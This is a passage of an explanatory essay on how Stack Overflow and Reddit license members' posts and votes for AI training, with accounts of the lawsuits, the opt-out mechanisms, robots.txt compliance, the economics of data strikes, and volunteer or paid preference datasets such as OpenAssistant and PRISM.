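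Stack Exchange showed moderators drafts of the 2024 change, and they probably improved it, but members learned of the watermark only when they found it. *Reshaping platform governmentality*, another study of the strike, concludes that the negotiations changed how the company exercises power over moderation. The company's handling of the data dump suggests that they changed how it makes commercial decisions much less.

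Data licensing had meanwhile become a permanent part of the business. In October 2026, Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) advertised Stack Data Licensing as one of three products, alongside advertising and a service for companies' internal knowledge. The company doesn't publish how much it earns from licensing. One critic estimated in 2025 that data sales might bring in as much as half of its recurring revenue, based partly on a report from its owner, the investment group Prosus, that Stack Overflow's losses had fallen by $65 million, to $33 million. That is weak evidence, since Stack Overflow had also laid off staff, which would reduce its losses too.

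The company's future income depends partly on whether people keep contributing. They asked only 1,304 new questions on Stack Overflow in July 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Stack Overflow快死了！新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026). Chandrasekar has argued that the decline mostly affects simple questions and that people still bring difficult ones to the site "because there's no other place", as Moneyweb's *How AI decimated this Prosus company* reports. If he is right, the new material may be worth more per question than the old. It is also the only part of the archive the company can still withhold, because other people already have copies of the rest.

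## What happened when Reddit put a price on its data?

Stack Exchange's founders had assured members that anyone could take a copy of the archive. Reddit gave no such guarantee, but for about fifteen years it let outsiders use its API for free, and they built phone apps, moderation tools and research collections with it. The company began charging for heavy use in 2023. Since then it has sold access to Google and OpenAI, sued companies it accuses of taking the data without paying, and started to close the remaining ways to get it for free.

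### A price per request

When Reddit announced paid access to its data in April 2023, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, cited AI developers' use of the data as a reason. He told the *New York Times* that Reddit had no need to let very large companies profit from it without paying. Fortune (2023) also quoted him as saying the site was valuable because people posted things "you'd only ever say in therapy, or A.A., or never at all". Members had written these candid posts for one another, often under pseudonyms, so the archive was sensitive as well as valuable.

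The price became public at the end of May. Heavy commercial users would pay 24 cents per 1,000 requests from 1 July. Christian Selig, who made Apollo, a popular iPhone app for reading Reddit, said the app had made 7 billion requests in the previous month. At the new price, that would cost about $1.7 million a month, or $20 million a year.

Charging per request costs an app much more than it costs someone collecting text. An app sends a request almost every time a person opens a thread or votes, while a program collecting comments can ask for 100 at a time. Reddit had about 16 billion comments at the end of 2023. Ignoring rate limits, fetching them all in batches of 100 would take 160 million requests and cost about $38,000. AI developers mainly needed Reddit's permission to train on the comments, which the API terms withheld and the company negotiated separately. The published price therefore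 affected mainly the apps, although Huffman had justified charging by pointing to AI.

Reddit did have a commercial case against the apps, because they used its servers and their users generally didn't see its advertisements. Huffman told members in June that Reddit "can no longer subsidize commercial entities that require large-scale data use". Access stayed free for small-scale use, for moderation tools and for non-commercial apps designed for people with disabilities.

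### The blackout of June 2023

On 12 June 2023, moderators began setting their subreddits to private, which closed them to the public. More than 8,000 subreddits took part. They planned to stay closed for 48 hours, Michigan Public (2023) reported, and the organisers called the charges "a step toward killing other ways of customizing Reddit". *Reddit is grappling with a user protest* (2023), an Associated Press story in Fortune, reported that members also worried about moderation and accessibility.

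The protest was about apps, and its demands had little to do with AI training. But a closed forum produces few new posts or votes, so the blackout had some of the effects of a data strike, though probably few participants intended one.

Huffman told staff in a memo, which The Verge published, that the protest would pass like earlier ones and hadn't significantly affected revenue. Many moderators then kept their forums closed beyond the 48 hours. Reddit warned that it would replace moderators who refused to reopen, and it removed some. Other moderators reopened their forums in ways that made them less useful. On r/pics, for example, members voted to allow only pictures of the comedian John Oliver. Reddit didn't change its price, and most of the forums were open again by the end of June, when Apollo and several other apps shut down.

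During the protest, Huffman compared moderators to "landed gentry" and suggested letting members vote them out, though he didn't propose letting members vote on the API price. He had a point about moderators, since a handful of them could close a forum with millions of subscribers. Some teams held a poll first, but nothing obliged them to.

J. Nathan Matias's *Going Dark* (2016) examines an earlier blackout, in July 2015, when a protest by the moderators of 2,278 subreddits led Reddit to negotiate over their demands. The 2023 protest involved more than three times as many subreddits but achieved much less. Reddit may have had more to lose by giving way in 2023, because it was preparing to go public and had begun to treat its data as a product.

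Reddit later made such a protest harder to repeat. Since September 2024, moderators have needed the company's approval to switch an established forum from public to private, though they may still restrict posting for up to a week without it. Reddit's vice president of community, Laura Nestler, said that moderators had used the old setting "to break the platform", but that protest was still allowed. The change protects readers from suddenly losing access to a forum they depend on, but it also requires moderators to get Reddit's permission for their most effective form of protest against the company.

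### What researchers and archivists lost

Reddit had cut off Pushshift, the main open archive of the site, a few weeks before the blackout. Pushshift had collected Reddit posts since 2015, and its founders reported in 2020 that the dataset held 651 million posts and 5.6 billion comments. More than a hundred academic papers had used it, and moderators used it to look up a member's history. In May 2023, Reddit said Pushshift was violating the API terms and hadn't responded to its messages. Reddit later restored access for approved moderators, but only for moderation.

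Researchers can apply to Reddit for data through a programme it introduced in 2024, which lets the company decide who studies the platform. Volunteers still circulate copies of the old archive, but researchers who use them have to justify using data that Reddit doesn't want them to have, as a Stanford team tried to do for SHP-2.

In August 2025 Reddit also limited the Internet Archive, whose Wayback Machine saves old versions of web pages. The Archive could still save Reddit's home page but not individual discussions. Reddit had found AI companies collecting its posts from the Archive's copies. Its spokesperson, Tim Rathschmidt, said the limits would last until the Archive could defend its site and respect users' privacy, including by removing deleted content, according to *Reddit blocks Internet Archive to end sneaky AI scraping*.

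The privacy concern was real, since some members said they had used the Wayback Machine to read comments that other people had deleted. But members had also turned to archives in 2023, when the API changes threatened forums they valued. The software developer Manton Reece (2025) asked whether Reddit wanted to protect its users or its income from selling their data to AI companies. The restriction could protect both, so it alone doesn't show which mattered more to Reddit.

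### What Google and OpenAI paid

Reddit disclosed its first large data licensing deals in February 2024, in the prospectus for its initial public offering. It had signed contracts in January worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years, and expected at least $66.4 million of that in 2024. The prospectus didn't break down the total by customer, but Reuters reported that Google was paying about $60 million a year. If Google's contract runs for three years at that rate, it accounts for about $180 million of the total.

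The deal with OpenAI followed in May 2024, so the $203 million doesn't include it. Neither company published the price. OpenAI got access to Reddit's content through the API, agreed to help build AI features for Reddit and became an advertiser on the site. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was a large shareholder in Reddit. OpenAI said that its chief operating officer had led the negotiations and that its independent directors had approved the deal.

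Reddit reports licensing income within "other revenue", a category that also includes smaller items such as subscriptions. The category totalled about $115 million in 2024. Rijo (2026) reported in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* that it was $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 35 per cent from a year earlier. Subtracting advertising from total revenue gives roughly $165 million for the year to September 2026, or about 5 per cent of total revenue. Advertising is growing faster, so licensing is becoming a smaller share of revenue.

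The contracts may matter to Reddit as much for visitors as for money. Google sends people to the site through its search results, but it also uses Reddit posts in AI summaries that can make a visit unnecessary. In July 2026, *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (Qué!, 2026) reported that lost traffic had led Reddit to debate whether to renew the $60 million deal. *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews* (Bell, 2026) quotes Huffman as saying, "People don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit."

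The decline continued into the autumn. In October, Reddit warned shareholders that if the trend persisted, daily visitors could fall by a low double-digit percentage in the last quarter of the year. Fewer visitors would probably mean fewer new members to write and vote, and so less of the fresh material that licensees pay for.

A three-year contract signed in January 2024 would end in January 2027. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Reddit wanted its next deals to pay more when its content was more useful in AI answers, and to bring more people to its forums. MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the existing agreements would continue while public access ended. No renewed terms were public by early December 2026.

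### What members were told and what they received

Reddit signed its deals with Google and OpenAI without asking members to approve either one, and told them afterward in public announcements. In March 2024, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, told Reddit that they were looking into the sale of members' content for AI training. Reddit said it didn't believe it had engaged in any unfair or deceptive practice.

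The licensing fees go to Reddit. Members grant it a "royalty-free" licence in the user agreement, so it owes an author nothing when it sells access to a post. Voters have no claim to a share either. Nick Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, says that Reddit won't compensate its users for their contributions.

The closest Reddit came to sharing the proceeds with its members was offering them stock to buy. When it went public in March 2024, it reserved 8 per cent of the shares on sale for a group that included eligible members and moderators, who could buy at $34, the same price large investors paid. The shares closed at just over $50 on the first day. Members who bought and held them have benefited from licensing income as part owners of the company. But they had to put up their own money, and people who had written or voted for years but could not afford shares got nothing.

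Members benefit indirectly when Reddit can pay for its servers and staff, but with advertising revenue of $847 million a quarter, the company probably doesn't need the licensing fees to stay open.

### Closing the free routes

In September 2026, Reddit announced that it would end public API access. It planned to cut off unregistered apps from 12 January 2027 and the rest in March. Developers can move their apps to Reddit's own platform and apply for funding to help. About 14,000 apps had registered by early October (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*). Moderators now have to find out whether Reddit's platform can replace tools that volunteers have spent years writing.

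The company also said it would end RSS feeds, which let people follow a forum from another program, on 13 November because of large-scale scraping (automated copying of web pages). It told RSS users, "There is no replacement" (Constantin, 2026, *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping*). Jeff Johnson, a software developer who ran a support forum for his product on Reddit, decided to leave. He doubted the explanation because Reddit already limited how often programs could request the feeds and could have tightened those limits. *Reddit to Remove RSS* (Tsai, 2026) collects his objections and those of other developers.

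Then, at the end of October, Huffman announced that Reddit would become mainly a site for people who log in. In the third quarter, most of its daily visitors (76.8 million of 130.3 million) weren't logged in. The front page and posts that people reach from search engines or shared links should remain open, and Reddit will test the limits outside the United States first. In a letter to shareholders, Huffman said the change would help with advertising and engagement, and protect Reddit's "extremely valuable corpus of data". *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it* (Oberoi, 2026) describes objections from many members.

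These changes make a contract with Reddit more valuable to anyone who wants preference data. Old collections such as SHP will still be available, but new posts and their scores will be much harder to get without Reddit's agreement. Requiring a login may also help Reddit in court, because anyone who creates an account expressly accepts the user agreement, while a company that scrapes public pages without one can argue that it never agreed to anything.

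### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, on 4 June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had copied Reddit content to train its Claude models without a licence. Anthropic had said in 2024 that it had stopped its programs from visiting the site, but Reddit counted more than 100,000 visits or attempted visits after that. Anthropic said it disagreed with Reddit's claims and would defend itself "vigorously".

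None of the five claims is for copyright infringement. Reddit has only a non-exclusive licence to members' posts, and in American law the holder of such a licence can't sue for infringement. Reddit relied on state law instead:

- Breach of contract: Anthropic broke the user agreement's ban on scraping for commercial purposes.
- Unjust enrichment: Anthropic profited unfairly by getting round Reddit's safeguards and restrictions.
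- Trespass to chattels: Anthropic's programs interfered with Reddit's servers, which are its property.
- Tortious interference: Anthropic disrupted the contract between Reddit and its members, including its promises about their privacy.
- Unfair competition: Anthropic used unlawful or unfair business practices.

The complaint cites the 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues, whose authors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Reddit uses the paper's list of 50 subreddits as evidence that Anthropic knew how valuable the forums were and had trained models on them. The paper is good evidence of both, but much weaker evidence of the visits Reddit complains of, because it describes research with an existing data dump, more than a year before Anthropic released Claude. The researchers used votes as well as text, but Reddit's claims don't depend on distinguishing between them. That could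 help Reddit, because copyright probably doesn't protect a vote total, while a contract that bans commercial scraping can cover the total along with the post.

Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's state-law claims were really copyright claims. Only federal courts can hear copyright claims, and the Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that protect rights equivalent to copyright. A judge deciding whether the Act overrides a claim asks whether copyright covers that kind of material and, if so, whether the claim requires proof of something beyond unauthorised copying.

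Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to state court on 30 March 2026. She agreed that the posts were the kind of material copyright covers, but found an "extra element" in each of Reddit's claims, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026). For example, the contract claim rests on a promise not to scrape for commercial use, and the unjust enrichment claim rests on bypassing safeguards and misrepresenting compliance.

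This ruling decided only which court would hear the case, not whether Anthropic did what Reddit alleges or whether that would be unlawful. The judge was assessing the claims as Reddit had described them, and she wrote that Anthropic had "allegedly misappropriated" the content. The summary at the top of *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) states that she found Anthropic bound by the user agreement, which makes the ruling sound more final than it was. No court had ruled on the merits by early December 2026.

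Reddit still has to prove that Anthropic accepted an agreement by sending programs to public pages. Its trespass claim also has to meet the standard in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), where California's Supreme Court held that electronic messages are a trespass only if they damage a computer system or impair how it works. A hundred thousand visits over many months may not have done either to a site with more than a hundred million visitors a day.

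In 2024, William Alsup, another judge of the same federal court, had taken a different view of a similar dispute. He dismissed claims by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data, a company that scraped and sold public posts. X's users owned the copyright in those posts, and he thought X was trying to use its terms to create a private copyright system. The same objection applies to Reddit, because its members also own their posts. Reddit's best answer is that it is enforcing promises about privacy and deletion that copyright law doesn't cover.

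### Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity

The second lawsuit concerns Reddit posts that appeared in Google's search results. Reddit filed it in federal court in Manhattan in October 2025 against Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, and three companies that collect web data or help others collect it, including SerpApi. Reddit alleges that the three companies got around the barriers Google uses to keep automated programs out of its results, and that Perplexity used the data they supplied. Part of the case relies on a US law against bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted works.

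Reddit says it created a test post that only Google's search engine could collect, and that Perplexity's answers contained the text within hours. If so, this is strong evidence that Perplexity was getting Reddit content through Google's results. It doesn't show that Perplexity trained a model on the post, and the company has said it summarises and cites Reddit discussions but doesn't train models on them.

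On 31 July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss most of the case, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reported that the claims against both companies can go ahead. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they could support a claim, so Reddit still has to prove those facts.

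Mike Masnick, the editor of the technology site Techdirt, argued in *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) that the lawsuit was more troubling than a routine dispute about AI training. Reddit was suing over Google's pages to protect posts whose copyright belonged to Reddit's members. He warned that if copying public search results can break the law in this way, new search engines, archivists and researchers could face similar claims, and large platforms could charge for material that anyone can read.

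The worry is reasonable, though the July ruling doesn't go that far. Reddit can reply that the defendants are businesses selling data on a large scale, and that it can't keep any promise about deleted posts if companies can collect them elsewhere. A court could accept that argument without preventing a historian from saving a page. But Reddit has also restricted the Internet Archive, a non-profit library, so readers and researchers have some reason to doubt that the restrictions will apply only to commercial scrapers.

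### Promises to people who aren't in court

Reddit's privacy argument rests on its Compliance API, which notifies companies that license its data when a member deletes a post. Their contracts then require them to remove the post from their copies. Reddit's complaint against Anthropic contrasts these licensees with a company that takes posts without a contract and receives no such notices. Such a company could keep a painful or embarrassing post after the member has deleted it.

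The system covers stored copies but not finished models. Its notices concern posts, so they don't help a voter who has changed their mind about AI training. Members aren't parties to Reddit's contracts and can't read them, so they depend on Reddit to keep the requirement in those contracts and check that licensees obey it.

Judge Thompson treated Reddit's interference claim as an attempt to vindicate its users' privacy rights, which Reddit's contract with them had created. But no user is a party to the case. Users can't decide what Reddit asks for or whether it settles, and they have no automatic right to a share of any money it wins.

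Reddit represents its members fairly well on some points. It has the money to sue, which hardly any member has, and members who want deleted posts to disappear would benefit if it won. But their interests can diverge on the main question, whether companies should train AI on members' posts. Reddit doesn't object to that, since it sells that use to Google and OpenAI, and a licence for Anthropic would be a natural way to settle the case. Nobody in either lawsuit is arguing for members who want a share of the fees, who want no company to train on what they wrote, or who want the archive to stay open to everyone, including AI developers.

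## Can members refuse, alone or together?

A member of Stack Overflow who objects to AI training can stop contributing, but can't opt out while continuing to answer and vote. A few other platforms have tried to offer members a way to refuse. Each had to decide how to treat people who never state a preference, and their efforts mostly concerned posts, not votes.

### Settings and preference signals

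Automattic, which owns Tumblr and the blogging service WordPress.com, leaves the choice to each blog's owner. In *Protecting User Choice* (2024), the company announced that it would share public posts with selected AI companies unless the owner opted out. It also blocks the major AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages in bulk) by default. An owner who does nothing therefore shares posts with the companies that have a deal with Automattic, but not with other major AI companies.

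Automattic promised that its partnerships would respect opt-outs. If a blog's owner opts out later, Automattic asks its partners to remove the blog's posts from material they already hold and from future training. Owners can't check whether the partners comply. 404 Media's *WordPress firehose allows AI companies to buy access to a million posts* reported that other companies also sell WordPress and Tumblr posts in bulk feeds, outside these partnerships.

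The announcement doesn't mention likes, Tumblr's nearest equivalent to upvotes. If a post's likes are shared along with it, the blog's owner decides for everyone who liked the post.

The social network Bluesky proposed a different arrangement in March 2025. As the newsletter Fediverse Report explains, members would declare whether outsiders may use their data for generative AI, bulk datasets, archiving or connections to other networks. The default is "undefined", and whoever collects the data decides how to treat that. Most people never change a default, so for most accounts the decision would fall to organisations that want the data. But if Bluesky had set the default to allow or refuse, it would have been deciding for people on other services that share its network.

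Some Bluesky users saw the proposal as an invitation to AI companies. The technology writer Molly White thought they had misread it, because companies were already collecting the data and a signal would at least let people object. But she worried that it relied on collectors acting in good faith. According to BusinessGhana's *Bluesky users debate plans around user data and AI training*, AI companies "are expected to respect this intent when they see it", but nothing in the proposal compels them to.

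Voluntary opt-out signals have a mixed record. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* describes Do Not Track, a 2009 standard for refusing online tracking that advertisers had no incentive to adopt and mostly ignored. A newer register called Do Not Train has more than 1.5 billion entries, and the developers of several models, including versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, have respected it.

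Bluesky's proposal suits votes better than Automattic's setting does. A like on Bluesky is a public record in the account of the person who gave it, so a preference for the whole account would presumably cover it. In 2026 a developer who posts as ngerakines published an extension with a separate preference for training, including RLHF. It also lets people set different rules for different kinds of record, so a member could allow training on posts but refuse it for likes. To offer the same choice, a forum that publishes only vote totals would, before releasing them, have to subtract the votes of members who refused.

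The organisation that develops Mastodon, social networking software used by many independent servers, tried to refuse on behalf of members of the two servers it runs. In June 2025 it announced terms that prohibited collecting those members' data to train language models, Fediverse Report wrote. The terms were due to take effect on 1 July, according to Neowin's *Mastodon updates terms of service to ban AI model training*. But members objected to other clauses, including forced arbitration, and the organisation put the terms on hold within weeks.

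It then asked members to comment on a new draft, and replacement terms took effect on 31 August 2026. In *Announcing new Terms of Service for our servers*, Kollmann (2026) says the new terms clarify who owns content and how servers share it, but doesn't mention AI training.

Mastodon's 2025 ban applied to "user data", which could have included likes as well as posts. Mastodon would have had to enforce it as a contract, and only for its own two servers. Posts spread to other servers with different rules. Connected Places reported on claims that Meta had gathered such posts for AI training. It notes that many servers' privacy policies allow other servers to download public content. Members were angry about the reports, even though the collection may have been legal.

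### What crawlers do with a refusal

The most common machine-readable refusal is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that particular crawlers shouldn't visit. The format dates from 1994 and has no means of enforcement. *terms.txt* (2026) adds that robots.txt can't distinguish training from other uses, so a site has to rely on AI companies to run separate, honestly named crawlers for each purpose. The file also belongs to the site, so a forum member can't edit it. The platform can't easily use it to refuse for only some members.

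Website owners began blocking AI developers' crawlers in large numbers in 2023. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, examined 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three widely used training collections. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) reports that in mid-2023 about 1 per cent of the text in these collections came from sites that fully blocked at least one AI-related crawler. By April 2024 the figure was 5 to 7 per cent. Among the largest sources, it rose in a year from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent, with news sites, forums and social media leading the increase.

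The audit also found that owners expressed their wishes inconsistently. In one of the collections, 45 per cent of the text came from sites whose terms of service restricted crawling, far more than robots.txt blocked. Among that collection's largest sources, sites supplying 26 per cent of the text blocked OpenAI's crawlers, while sites supplying 4 per cent blocked Meta's. Owners had probably heard of OpenAI's crawler and not of Meta's, since few can have had a reason to trust Meta that much more.

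In August and September 2025, 10.6 per cent of the million most popular websites fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). Some news sites blocked all the popular AI crawlers except one, because they had a licensing agreement with its owner. For these sites, the refusal was partly a way to protect a sale, so it is weak evidence of whether the people who wrote the material objected to training.

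The best experiment gives fairly clear evidence that some of the best-known crawlers obey robots.txt and others often don't. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, changed the file on a busy Duke University website every two weeks and tracked crawlers' requests. When the file barred most crawlers from every page, GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot requested only the file itself, which was still permitted. Permitted requests made up 20 per cent of the total for PerplexityBot and 3 per cent for Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The average for crawlers that collect AI training data was 77 per cent.

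GPTBot complied with a complete ban more often than with a partial one. When the file left one section of the site open, only 31 per cent of its requests followed the rules. The experiment covered a single site and could assess only crawlers that gave a name. Some apparent violations may have come from impostors. Programs that imitated an ordinary browser hardly complied at all.

More recent figures come from TollBit, a company that sells websites tools for charging AI companies and so benefits if robots.txt looks weak. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* put the share of AI requests that ignored the file at 13 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reported that the share had risen to 30 per cent by the last quarter. Much of this traffic is not for training. ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question, ignored the file most in that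 quarter, with 42 per cent of its visits going to sites that had blocked it.

OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to such visits because a person asked for the page. Perplexity agrees, while Anthropic says all its crawlers respect the file, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). A site can therefore refuse training by OpenAI with some confidence, but its discussions may still appear in ChatGPT's answers.

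Blocking at the network level is harder to ignore than a request. In September 2026, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, began blocking training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements, for sites that newly join its service. The block only stops crawlers that Cloudflare can recognise. PPC Land cites research by Rutgers and Wharton which found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks. A platform that depends on advertising may not want to lose that traffic for its members' sake.

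### Why deletion comes too late

A member who misses the chance to refuse can still try deleting their posts. But volunteers and companies already hold copies of the Stack Exchange and Reddit archives, and deleting a post from the site doesn't remove it from those copies.

Withdrawing a vote has even less effect. In the freelancing exchange, four people who upvoted the chosen reply would have to withdraw their votes to reverse the order. This would change only one pair out of the millions in Alibaba's collection, and only for models not yet trained.

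Removing something from a finished model is harder still. The dependable way is to retrain the model without the data, which can be enormously expensive. Cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, are meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain material, but they are unreliable. In some tests, supposedly forgotten text came back after a little further training, or when the model's numbers were stored at lower precision. Researchers can test whether a passage of text remains by trying to get the model to repeat it, but a vote has no text to repeat, so a voter would have no practical way to check that its influence was gone.

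Regulators can order a company to delete a model as well as the data used to train it. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2021 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. The paper concludes that users can protest effectively by deleting their data en masse only if the law makes companies retrain or delete their models regularly. No such requirement exists for language models.

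### How many people would have to stop

*Data Leverage* also describes how people can act together. Data leverage is the public's power over technology companies, which comes from those companies' dependence on data that people generate. Vincent and colleagues call the work of generating this data "data labor", and they include liking and rating in it. A group can use its leverage by withholding or deleting data (a data strike), supplying misleading data, or giving data to a competitor.

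Producing misleading data is a poor way for a forum to resist AI training. Members could agree to upvote bad answers, but this would harm the forum's readers long before any AI developer noticed.

The most relevant research on strikes concerns recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated different kinds of strikes and concluded that they could be effective. According to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike?*, about 30 per cent of Netflix's users, or 55 million people at the time, would have had to delete their data to seriously damage its recommendations.

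So many people have to take part because each additional piece of data usually improves a model less than the one before. Suppose a reward model gains one percentage point of accuracy every time its training data doubles. The loss from a strike that removes a fraction s of the data is then

loss in points = log₂(1 / (1 − s))

The model loses about half a point if 30 per cent of the data disappears, a full point if half does, and three points if seven-eighths does.

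A forum strike would probably remove much less than that, because members can withhold only what they haven't yet contributed. If an archive had grown at a steady rate for 15 years and every member then stopped posting and voting for a year, it would end up about 6 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been. On the same assumption, the model would lose less than a tenth of a point. Netflix is more vulnerable to a strike because it needs to know what each subscriber currently likes.

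Real reward models may be even less sensitive. Alibaba's researchers trained one on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone and another on votes from across the network, and the first did almost as well as the second on a standard test. Members of the other sites could therefore have refused without changing that score much.

These averages can hide the effect of a small group that knows something others don't. Vincent and colleagues suggest that strikers recruit especially active users or target a single subject, such as one genre of film. Programmers who answer questions about a newly released language could also strike effectively, since there is no older archive on it to use instead. Their strike would also leave beginners without help.

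Strikers could instead give their data to a competitor. Vincent and Hecht (2021) simulated this approach in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?* It lets members keep contributing, as some former Stack Exchange members did on Codidact, but it puts pressure on a company only if that company can't get the same data. If the new site publishes everything under an open licence, the developer that members meant to punish can generally download it too.

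It is also hard to get enough people to act. *Data Leverage* cites a survey in which half of respondents were interested in changing or stopping their use of a company's technology in protest, and 30 per cent said they were already doing so. When Stack Overflow announced its deal with OpenAI, some members tried to erase their contributions. ABC News reported that the company's chief executive put their number in the "low hundreds", out of 100 million users. Most of those users only read the site, and the company had an interest in making the protest sound small. Even so, the protest was far too small to affect a model. Sarah Gilbert, the Reddit moderator and researcher, told reporters that a larger part of the population "just kind of feels helpless".

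### A fall in posting that nobody organised

Stack Overflow has nevertheless lost far more contributions than any strike has withheld. To measure ChatGPT's part in this, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared weekly posts there with posts on four similar sites (*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, 2023). Two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at in its early months. The others served programmers in Russia and China, where it wasn't officially available. A holiday, or anything else that reduced posting on all five sites, therefore wouldn't count as an effect of ChatGPT.

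ChatGPT reduced posting on Stack Overflow by an estimated 16 per cent on average, and the effect grew to about 25 per cent by the end of April 2023. Weekly posts fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 in six months, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate of decline. Discussions of popular languages such as Python and JavaScript were among those that shrank most.

New posts received, on average, about as many upvotes and downvotes as before, so total votes on new posts must have fallen roughly in line with the number of posts. The researchers took the steady votes per post as a sign that ChatGPT was replacing good questions and answers as well as poor ones. The supply of preference pairs may have fallen faster than the number of posts, since a pair needs two answers to the same question and the estimated drop in questions alone, 12 per cent, was smaller than the drop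 in posts overall.

Posting fell because people had found a quicker way to get an answer, not because they were on strike. Nearly all of the data predates the moderators' walkout of June 2023, and the drop was largest where ChatGPT was a good substitute rather than where members had the strongest complaints. They weren't demanding anything, so the company couldn't have brought them back by changing its policy on data. By the summer of 2026, the site had lost most of the activity that a strike could have interrupted.

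The loss of posts also affects AI developers differently than a strike would. When someone asks ChatGPT a question instead of posting it publicly, OpenAI gets a private conversation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warned that this could strengthen OpenAI's early lead, because it could learn from those conversations while competitors had less new public material to train on.

### Bargaining power in 2026

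Members who stop voting now have little leverage over an AI developer, who can keep using the old votes or turn to substitutes such as paid annotators and AI-generated judgments. The substitutes may reflect a particular forum's values less accurately, but that matters only to a developer who wants to serve that forum's members or people like them.

New posts give members more leverage than votes do. According to Digiday, visits by training crawlers fell by about 15 per cent between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while visits by programs that look up pages for AI answers rose by about a third. A chatbot can't look up an experience that nobody has posted, so AI developers would notice sooner if members stopped writing about this month's software update or a newly opened clinic than if members stopped voting on old answers.

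If members refused together, the platform would notice first, because it needs them every day to attract readers, sell advertisements and offer fresh material to its licensees. That doesn't guarantee a result. The 2023 strike led Stack Exchange to negotiate, but Reddit waited for its blackout to end. Members' best chance of influencing AI training is therefore to pressure the platform while it is negotiating a licensing deal, if they learn of the deal in time.

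## What has been tried to give people a say in preference data?

Refusing to contribute is a weak way to influence how a model behaves. Since 2023, several projects have instead invited people to help shape that behaviour. The projects differ in who takes part, how the organisers choose them, what they decide, and whether the result binds anyone. Participants may decide the labels on individual answers, the rules a model should follow, or what others may do with the data.

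### Volunteers who knew what they were making

The largest group of volunteers worked on OpenAssistant, a project to build openly available chatbots and the data to train them. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people took part. In each conversation, one volunteer wrote a question, others replied as if they were the chatbot, and others ranked the replies from best to worst.

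The organisers merged people's rankings of the replies into one overall order, using a variant of a voting method that compares each reply with the others. Any two replies in that order can form a preference pair. The published collection has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings.

Anyone could join, and the organisers told volunteers that they were contributing to a public dataset. Forum voters never had that information. Volunteers could also choose to be named on a public list of contributors. In a survey of 270 volunteers, more than 95 per cent said they were glad to have taken part.

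Open recruitment didn't produce a balanced group, however. According to the survey, 89.1 per cent of contributors were men, and the median age was 26. The organisers announced the survey on the project's chat server, so it probably reached mainly the most active people. A small number of heavy users also supplied a large share of the data, so their tastes count for more.

Volunteers decided which replies ranked highest, but the organisers wrote the guidelines, in which they asked for replies that were polite, helpful, concise, friendly and mindful of safety. Moderators could delete messages at their discretion. Once the organisers had released the collection under a permissive licence, any company could train on it without asking the volunteers again. The organisers advised, but did not require, people to use the resulting models only for academic research.

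The rankings were also less useful than the organisers had hoped, as RLHF improved their models on only some tests. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that this was partly because volunteers had ranked replies written by people, not by the model being trained. Forum votes also rate replies written by people, so informed consent alone doesn't remove this weakness.

### Ratings with a person attached

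In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to collect ratings that, unlike a forum's net votes, show whose preferences they record. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. These included samples meant to match the adult populations of the United Kingdom and the United States in age, gender and ethnicity.

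Participants gave informed consent and filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI model should behave. They then talked to some of 21 language models about subjects they chose. For some conversations, the researchers asked them to pick something that people in their community disagree about. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and links each rating to a pseudonymous profile.

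With these profiles, developers can compare ratings across groups or give more weight to underrepresented groups. Participants lose some privacy, however, because many conversations deal with religion, abortion or personal relationships. The terms of use forbid identifying participants.

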